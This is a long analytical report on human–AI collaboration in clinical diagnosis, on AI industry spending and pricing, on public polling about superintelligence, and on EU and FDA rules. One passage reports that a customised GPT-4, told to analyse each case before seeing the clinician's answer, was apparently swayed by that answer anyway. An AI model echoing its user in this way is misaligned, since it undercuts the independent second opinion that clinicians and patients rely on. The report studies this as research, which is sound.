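The first well-known trial with a large language model was disappointing. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, though some of its lead may be because the researchers had refined their instructions and used it more skilfully than the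 doctors did.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a more structured method with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. The paper gives the score for the AI alone as 90% in one place and 87% in another. Neither team score differed significantly from the AI's, so the method brought clinicians close to the AI's performance but did not raise them above it.

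Two studies used harder or more specialised questions. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on complex cases and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease before and after seeing advice from CORA, a system that cites medical sources.

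| Study | AI model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA, using Llama 4 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure is calculated from the published breakdown and covers only the 192 questions that three physicians rated. The AI working alone scored highest in all four studies.

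The kidney trial also gives a reason to distrust comparisons of the same doctors before and after they see the AI's advice. Doctors who knew the advice was coming got only 25.4% right before they saw it, compared with 37.2% for doctors who had no AI. They may have made less effort, or the groups may have differed by chance, but in either case a before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. Chanda and colleagues relied on such a comparison, and Everett and colleagues took their 75% baseline from doctors who were about to receive a second opinion.

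Results for treatment decisions are similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 92 physicians, those who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who did not. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the physicians using GPT-4 also took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

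### Trials with real patients

Testing the AI alone on written cases can't show whether patients benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training. Half of the clinicians received automatic AI advice as they wrote their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. Clinicians who received the AI advice wrote better notes and treatment plans. The system cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having.

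The most impressive result comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial, an AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that most needed only one reader. Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal system, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise, which suggests that the lighter workload did not cause more missed tumours.

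Neither trial had the AI work alone, so both test only the lower standard. The Swedish result supports dividing the work, because the AI took over the sorting and radiologists kept the final judgement. A radiologist can also check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis can take as much thought as making one.

### Why teams fall short of their better member

The arithmetic of overruling an AI is unforgiving. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. The person corrects a share c of its mistakes, but wrongly overrules a share w of its correct answers. The team's accuracy is

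a + (1 − a)c − aw

so the person improves on the AI only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person who catches 40% of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 10% of its correct answers lowers accuracy to 85%. To help, the person would have to overrule fewer than 4.4% of the correct answers. If the AI improves to 99%, the limit falls to 0.4%.

The main problem in the kidney trial was under-reliance, which means rejecting good advice. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the doctor switched to the right answer in only 85 of them. Bad advice did much less harm, turning just one of 69 correct answers into a wrong one. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with urgent alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases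 and partly in another 57.3%.

Over-reliance is the opposite mistake. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made the suggestions wrong far more often than a real product's would be, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals. An AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. In a study of ten readers, the typical reader found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but 39% when using an AI that had failed to flag them.

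Explanations don't reliably solve this. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer. If a citation seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the same citations that help a doctor accept good advice may make bad advice convincing. Training may not be enough either. In another trial in Sánchez's review, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and deliberate errors in the AI's advice still made their reasoning worse.

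Doctors can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggest that the answer affected its analysis anyway. If so, the analysis is much less useful as a second opinion, because it isn't independent of the doctor's.

A person's best advantage is often knowing relevant facts that the AI doesn't. For example, a doctor may know that a patient stopped taking the last tablets because they caused nausea. Trials with written cases probably understate what doctors contribute, because someone has already questioned the patient and typed up the relevant facts. But the advantage lasts only while the AI lacks this information, and a system that listened to consultations and read the full medical record would have much of it.

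Keeping people involved also takes time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found no overall time saving when clinicians used language models, though the true effect could be anywhere from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. In the Swedish screening trial, AI saved a lot of work because it replaced some of the reading instead of adding another opinion to consider.

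The human partner may even get worse over time. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. A change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall, and nobody has shown that the loss is permanent. If the loss is real, relying on AI weakens the skill that people need to catch its mistakes.

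### Testing AI together with people

Most AI tests score a model working alone, so developers learn little about how well it works with people. In 2025 Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", named after the nickname for human–computer chess teams. According to *UpBench* (2025), people and AI would solve tasks together, and the tests would measure how much the AI helped and how well people could understand it. The proposal follows from Brynjolfsson's argument that imitating people should not be the main goal of AI.

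Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that contests between a lone AI and a lone person steer developers towards replacing people, and that testing people and AI as teams would steer them towards collaboration. Developers tend to improve what they can measure, but a new test wouldn't remove the economic incentives to automate.

Tests with people are also slow and expensive. A company can run a thousand automated questions overnight, while a trial with 50 doctors takes weeks and its result depends on which doctors took part. A team score can mislead too. If a team scores 90% and its AI would have scored 95% alone, the person made the result worse, but a developer could still advertise the collaboration as a success. Vaccaro and colleagues want experiments to report separate scores for the person, the AI and the team, which would reveal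 such cases.

### Improving AI together

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, proposes building AI that does AI research with people instead of AI that improves itself alone. People would help the AI become more capable, and the AI would improve people's knowledge and research. The researchers expect this to produce important new ideas faster than self-improvement would, and to be easier to understand and steer.

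The promise of speed depends on their view that AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. If so, people would supply something the AI lacks, as the human partner did in early computer chess. That advantage could disappear as AI takes over more of the research, and a company that kept people closely involved would then fall behind one that didn't.

The safety argument could last longer, because people don't have to be better researchers than the AI as long as they understand the work well enough to notice when it is going wrong. The medical experiments suggest that even this may be hard, since trained doctors often couldn't tell good advice from bad in their own field. No trial has yet compared co-improvement with self-improvement over several generations of AI.

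### Brain–computer interfaces

Some people hope to keep up with AI by connecting it to the brain. Today's experimental implants have the more modest aim of helping people who are paralysed. They record brain signals, which software translates into cursor movements, text or speech. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who had lost her speech communicate at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. Such an implant helps its user express what they already want to say, but adds no knowledge or judgement.

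By contrast, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts tiny robots in the bloodstream by the late 2030s and a complete merger of people and machines by 2045. The essay in Communications of the ACM objects that this assumes all intelligence is computable, although nobody knows how to represent common sense and some practical skills in a computer. It also argues that a new technology may not always arrive to continue exponential growth when an old one reaches its limits.

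A faster connection wouldn't by itself fix the problems in the medical trials. The kidney doctors saw the correct diagnosis and still rejected it about half the time, so they needed a better way to judge it.

### Where a person still adds something

People are likely to contribute longest where their own wishes define success, as in the strategic decisions that Drexler discussed or a patient's choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. People also keep an advantage where the relevant facts come from a physical examination or a relationship of trust and nobody has written them down.

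A human check can be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, because it may prevent a rare but costly mistake. Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 cases introduces 20 small errors costing $1,000 each, but prevents one disaster costing $1 million. The review saves $980,000, less the reviewer's pay. That saving depends on the reviewer recognising the disaster, and reviewers sometimes don't, as with the radiologists who overlooked cancers that the AI had missed.

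AI is most likely to replace people in well-defined tasks with a clear right answer. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, an AI checked photographs of the eye for disease, with no specialist reviewing its results. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. AI could also take over much of diagnosis from written information, if it can perform as well with the messier information of real clinics as it does on tests.

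In some of these tasks, institutions will keep a person mainly for accountability. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* argues that people must be the ones accountable because AI "cannot bear responsibility". For example, the French health company Alan requires a physician to rate each of its medical chatbot's replies within 15 minutes, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). A named doctor gives patients someone to question or complain about, which may be worth paying for even if the doctor rarely changes an answer.

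Having a person sign off on an AI's decision makes it safer only if that person has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. Sánchez suggests that hospitals track how often clinicians overrule the AI and how well they perform without it. A hospital could also slip known errors into the cases clinicians review and count how many they catch.

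## What companies fund, customers use and the public wants

Investors and technology companies are putting far more money into general models than into specialised AI. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that people should stay in control of it. The spending shows what is profitable under today's prices and rules, and the polls give some idea of which rules voters would accept.

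### Where the money goes

Developers of general AI have recently raised much larger funding rounds than specialists. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $30 billion round and OpenAI announced one of $110 billion. Waymo, one of the best-funded specialists, announced $16 billion the same month, and it has to pay for cars as well as software. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that uses AI to design drugs, raised $600 million in its first outside round in March 2025. These figures are for single rounds, not total funding.

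Much of the money pays for computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. In February 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year and Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, much of it for AI.

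A company that spends $38 billion before its first sale needs a very large number of customers, which strengthens the incentive to build general models. But its data centres could also run thousands of specialised models, so building them doesn't commit the company to general AI.

Customers often pay for one particular use. When Anthropic raised its $30 billion, it estimated its annual revenue at $14 billion, based on recent sales, and said that more than $2.5 billion of this came from Claude Code, its programming agent. Programmers buy Claude Code for help with one kind of work, but it runs on a general model. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. These figures don't measure profit, however, and both companies spend much more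 on chips than most software firms do.

### Falling prices

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, scoring 75% with an OpenAI model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

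At this rate, the saving from a cheaper specialised model shrinks quickly. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on a general model, and a specialised one could do the same work for a twentieth of the price. Switching would save $950,000 in the first year. If both prices then fell 13-fold, the saving in the second year would be only about $73,000, which might not be enough to pay the engineers who keep the specialised model up to date. If only the general model got cheaper, it would match the specialised model's price in about 14 months.

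The firm might use far more AI as the price fell, which would keep the saving large. Prices also fall more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A low price doesn't help a general model that is too slow or inaccurate for the job, as in weather forecasting.

Customers who always want the best model may not pay less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that running the leading models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Test scores also don't include the cost of having a person check the work, which doesn't fall with the price of chips.

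Falling prices give developers a reason to keep building more capable general models. The best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. No company can therefore charge much for the same ability for long. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that firms selling services built on other companies' models have a similar problem, because their customers can leave whenever a competitor offers something better and cheaper.

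The leading models are also close in quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings based on votes in which people compare two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI fourth with 1,481, a gap that would give Anthropic's model about 53% of the votes in a direct comparison. Stanford HAI concludes that competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. That gives specialised firms an opportunity, although developers of general models can compete for the same customers.

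### How much paid work general agents can do

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals an average of about 29 hours each. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

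An agent that fails more than half the time can still take a lot of work from people. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an agent costs $20 and checking its work costs $60. If the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer only when it fails, the average cost is about $434 at a 41% success rate and $665 at 2.5%. In this example, trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds more than about 13% of the time, a rate the leading agents passed within roughly a year.

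The calculation assumes that clients can recognise bad work cheaply, which is easier with an animation than with a structural drawing. The index also leaves out projects that require discussion with clients. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. General agents can therefore take over many individual pieces of paid work, but the evidence that they can take over whole jobs is much weaker.

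### What the companies say they are building

Most of the leading AI companies want to build general intelligence or something beyond it. OpenAI's charter sets AGI as the goal, and in January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond that, for superintelligence. Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory later that year. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google's definition of AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". It also reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". Mann would say it had arrived when AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, without revealing what they were.

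Fletcher and Khan call these definitions political instruments, because each one draws attention to what the company does well and influences what investors and regulators ask it to prove. A company's spending is better evidence of its intentions than its definition is. Several company leaders now want governments to slow AI down, yet Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A company can support a slowdown and still increase its spending, because it would lose ground to competitors if it slowed down alone.

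In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that the division would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning extremely capable AI that always serves people. He wants systems with limited autonomy that are aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. This is close to Aguirre's Tool AI. Although Microsoft uses the word "superintelligence", a system that surpassed every doctor but could do nothing else would be specialised AI.

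The promise is hard to test because Suleyman set no measurable limit on autonomy or generality in his announcement. Nobody outside Microsoft can enforce the promise either. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's general models, so it can profit from systems that don't have the limits it promises for its own.

### What Americans say they want

In two polls that used different methods, most Americans said AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% of adults chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government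 to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

These questions don't distinguish between specialised AI and superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose executive director is Aguirre, commissioned a poll that does. It surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Since 30% of respondents said "never", slightly more than half of the 64% would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe and controllable.

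The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, so the wording of its survey matters. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description of superhuman AI that respondents read first. It mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, but added that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. That claim may have made people more cautious. Respondents could also support several policies at once. Among those who worked in AI, slow and heavily regulated development was the most popular option, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

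Of the people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. This makes it harder to attribute the opposition to ignorance about AI. Opposition was already common in September 2023, when 63% of voters in a YouGov poll said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

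### How the alternatives change the answer

Support for a ban depends heavily on what else people can choose. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey that asked 1,007 likely voters about the same kind of ban twice, with a different alternative each time. In September, two other firms asked about a pause. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill in Congress.

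| Pollster | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same kind of ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Public First | Pause AI development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

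Two-thirds of voters preferred standards to a ban, but most of them would apparently take the ban if the only alternative were no rules. Data for Progress found more support for a pause than Public First did, perhaps because the pause it asked about came with safety rules and left most AI legal. A third September poll, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), offered slowing down as an option. Very few of its 2,051 respondents wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China.

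None of these polls offered a choice between superintelligence and controlled tools. The Future of Life Institute's respondents rated curing diseases as the best reason to develop expert-level AI, with 83% calling it a good reason, but they weren't asked whether they would rather get the cures from specialised systems. The AI Policy Institute's poll came closer, with 82% agreeing that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. But agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing between policies, and the statement didn't mention what people might give up by waiting.

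Questions about specific decisions give better evidence that people want human–machine teams. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool and 27% use AI every day. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on a loan, a job application or parole without human supervision. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 81% wanted both an AI and a person to read medical scans, even if AI were proven more accurate. Some may have assumed that two readers are better than one, though experiments on human–AI teams often contradict this. Others may want someone to be accountable for mistakes.

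People can use AI every day and still want the government to restrict it. In an October poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who gave up a chatbot would lose its benefits and do almost nothing to prevent superintelligence, much as one driver who gives up a car barely reduces pollution. High usage is therefore poor evidence that people want companies to build superintelligence.

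Polls differ on which age groups worry most about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The October poll found the opposite pattern, with 65% of people under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions and samples differed. The AI Policy Institute surveyed people who had volunteered for online panels, and the young adults who volunteer may not be typical of their age group.

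### The election of November 2026

Strong opinions about AI don't necessarily decide votes. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

AI seems to have mattered more by the midterm elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half. But voters could name any number of major factors, and about nine in ten named government corruption. When CBS News (2026) asked voters for their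 single most important issue, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second. Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the governing party.

Voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballots, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The article's own August survey of 1,000 adults found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or its industry. The votes are therefore weak evidence of opposition to superintelligence. Limits on data centres would still hurt developers of general models most, because they need the most computing.

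### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers know more about the technology than voters do, but surveys of them go out of date quickly. In the largest survey before 2025, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 published researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The researchers answered before AI agents could do much useful work, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

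In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. 77% would rather design AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly. But 70% opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until AGI could be fully controlled. About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, though some may have changed their minds since. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field. Their answers suggest that many researchers dislike the race to AGI but don't want governments to forbid it.

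Some people inside the companies are much more worried. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. This is one well-informed person's estimate, and we can't infer from it how many of his colleagues agree.

### What open letters can show

Open letters have the same limitation. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Its signatories included AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). The list shows that a ban has respected scientific supporters and appeals to people who agree on little else, but not what share of scientists support it, because nobody counted those who read the statement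 and declined to sign.

A signature is also weak evidence of what a person would accept instead. In Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers presented controllable tools for health, energy and education as the alternative. But the statement's central demand was the ban, and people could sign it because they feared extinction, unemployment or offending God, without having any opinion on tools.

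In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their signatures carry more weight in one respect, because employees can see how their companies work and may risk their careers by criticising them. But colleagues who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign, and some who agreed may have kept quiet to protect their jobs. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees would give a much better estimate of opinion inside the companies.

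The employees also asked for less than the October signatories did. Being able to slow AI down is equally useful to people who want to stop at specialised systems and people who want to build superintelligence carefully.

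## How existing law treats specialised and general AI

The main AI laws now in force affect what specialised and general systems cost to sell, but they neither forbid superintelligence nor require companies to build specialised systems. Some rules apply to any technology used for a particular purpose, such as diagnosing disease or ranking job applicants. Others apply to a model because of its size or abilities, whatever people use it for.

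### Two tracks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains both kinds of rule. Under its use-based rules, one of the two ways an AI system can be "high-risk" is by belonging to a regulated product, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and product law must require an outside body to assess it. In one of the draft's examples, an AI that controls combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but an AI that only schedules the heating around a household's habits is not.

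A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. In either case, the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and make the system suitably accurate.

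Under the model-based track, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. Their tests must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

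According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 passed that level in 2023, while AlphaFold was far below it. The threshold triggers duties but does not cap the size of a model. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology improves.

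A specialist who adapts someone else's general-purpose model is usually not regulated as the provider of a new one. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, the specialist counts as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the computing that trained the original.

### What applies now

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The duties for general-purpose AI kept their original dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists both sets of dates.

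| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission's AI Office also gained its full powers to investigate and punish providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. As of December 2026, the Act therefore places more duties on a leading general model than on a specialised program that ranks job applicants. Older laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety still apply to both.

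The postponement also includes a grace period. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The grace period favours a device that does one job the same way for years over a product whose developer keeps replacing the underlying model.

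### When a chatbot counts as high-risk

Classification depends on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's draft would largely prevent providers of general systems from avoiding the high-risk category by describing no particular use. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose would include them. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses.

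In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The firm adds that a customer who puts a general system to a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties. The draft isn't binding, and its consultation closed in July 2026.

If the Commission keeps this approach, developers will have a reason to restrict their products. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft leaves general-purpose systems out of the category for election influence if they have sufficient safeguards against that use. A lawyer suggests in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that providers might compete on their restrictions. The result would be narrower products built on models that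 remain general.

The Act also rewards modest roles. A system with an Annex III purpose can escape the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions and meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.
- It prepares material for an assessment that a person will make.

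A tool that puts CVs into a standard format may qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants will not. A company cannot avoid this by splitting a ranking tool into several small programs, because regulators would look at their combined effect. Systems that profile individuals never qualify. For other systems, the exemption gives companies a reason to choose a human–machine team, in which a person makes the decision, over full automation.

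### How the FDA clears medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker states the intended use, including who may operate the device and on which patients, and supplies evidence for it. Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and most of them analyse medical images.

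A stated use can be very specific. In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a suspicious patch of skin to look for signs of cancer. The authorisation covers doctors who are not dermatologists using it on patients aged 40 or over to decide whether to refer them to a specialist. Doctors may not use it as the only basis for a diagnosis.

The FDA applies the same approach to devices built on broader models. In 2025 it cleared an Aidoc program that flags rib fractures on scans. Aidoc built the program on a model trained on many kinds of medical data, but the clearance covers only rib fractures, not the model. To add another condition, a company must show that the device works for it too. The company can get certain future changes authorised in advance if it describes them precisely, but this is difficult when another company owns the underlying model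 and decides when to update it.

Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so needs no clearance, if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the reasons for its advice independently. The exemption favours software that works with a doctor over software that acts alone, but it relies on doctors who can check the advice to do so well. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

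General chatbots mostly avoid review because their developers do not claim a medical purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

### Utah's acne pilot

US states decide who may prescribe medicines, and Utah has begun to let AI do it within strict limits. On 5 October 2026 the state started a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

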